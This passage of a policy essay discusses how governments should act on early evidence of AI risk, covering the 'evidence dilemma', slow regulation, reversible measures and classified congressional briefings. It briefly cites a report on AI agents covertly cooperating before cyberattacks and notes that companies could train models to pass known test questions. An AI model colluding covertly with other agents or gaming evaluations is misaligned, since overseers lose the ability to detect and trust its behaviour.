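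CNAS gives a case where early action might have been a mistake. In 2023, more than 1,000 people in technology signed a letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. CNAS argues that the United States would have lost major advances if governments and companies had stopped development because of these early fears. That is a fair argument against a long halt, though the signatories had asked for a pause of at least six months. It is much weaker against tests, plans or an order that expires automatically.

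The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but good evidence about its risks appears slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report itself illustrates the danger of waiting, because it covers evidence published before December 2025, and Anthropic announced Mythos within five months of that cut-off.

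Ordinary lawmaking is much slower. According to CNAS, a US agency typically takes two to three years to make a regulation. The length of programming task that AI could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days the administration spent preparing its AI Action Plan in 2025. Governments can move faster in an emergency. Congress and the president agreed on a huge relief law in little more than a week in March 2020, but COVID-19 was already spreading by then.

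Waiting can also lead to worse rules. CNAS cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody. After that accident and the far worse one at Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Officials who have prepared a limited measure are less likely to adopt a sweeping one after a scare.

George and Holl advise against treating a warning as a request for one large decision. This makes the dilemma less severe, because officials can take cheap or reversible measures while the evidence is still modest. Some measures also produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that governments have leading developers report more about their systems, partly so that researchers can study the risks. Such a rule would be useful even if the danger turned out smaller than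 feared.

It remains difficult to decide whether to take an expensive measure that requires years of work and may never be needed. Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that leaders could foresee many of the forces behind past crises, including the attacks of September 2001, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take. Planning a measure costs far less than carrying it out and shortens the delay if stronger evidence arrives, but a plan cannot replace a laboratory or stockpile that takes three years to build.

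### Restricted briefings

Legislators may have to fund these measures or write them into law, and a general warning may not persuade them to do so. In a closed briefing, testers could show a committee what a model did without publishing instructions that others could follow. CNAS suggests that some or all of each quarterly report to Congress could be classified, with a public version also released. Congress could also name issues that would automatically prompt a fuller report.

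Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Legislators cannot check a classified claim with an independent scientist who lacks clearance, and they cannot fully explain their votes to the public. The President's Daily Brief of August 2001 was highly restricted, and nobody questioned its inflated count of FBI investigations. People who do not see the original may also get a misleading version, as the attorney general did the day after the president's briefing, when the CIA removed the most recent material from his copy.

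The White House has already taken secrecy about AI further than this purpose requires. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it decided not to release its framework for evaluating advanced models. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding the criteria and procedures.

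Governments could withhold much less. In the biological example, the director could publish all five entries in the table, the date a model crossed the threshold, and her decision. She would need to withhold only the exact tasks and the model's answers. A few independent scientists with security clearance could examine those and say publicly whether the evidence supports her decision.
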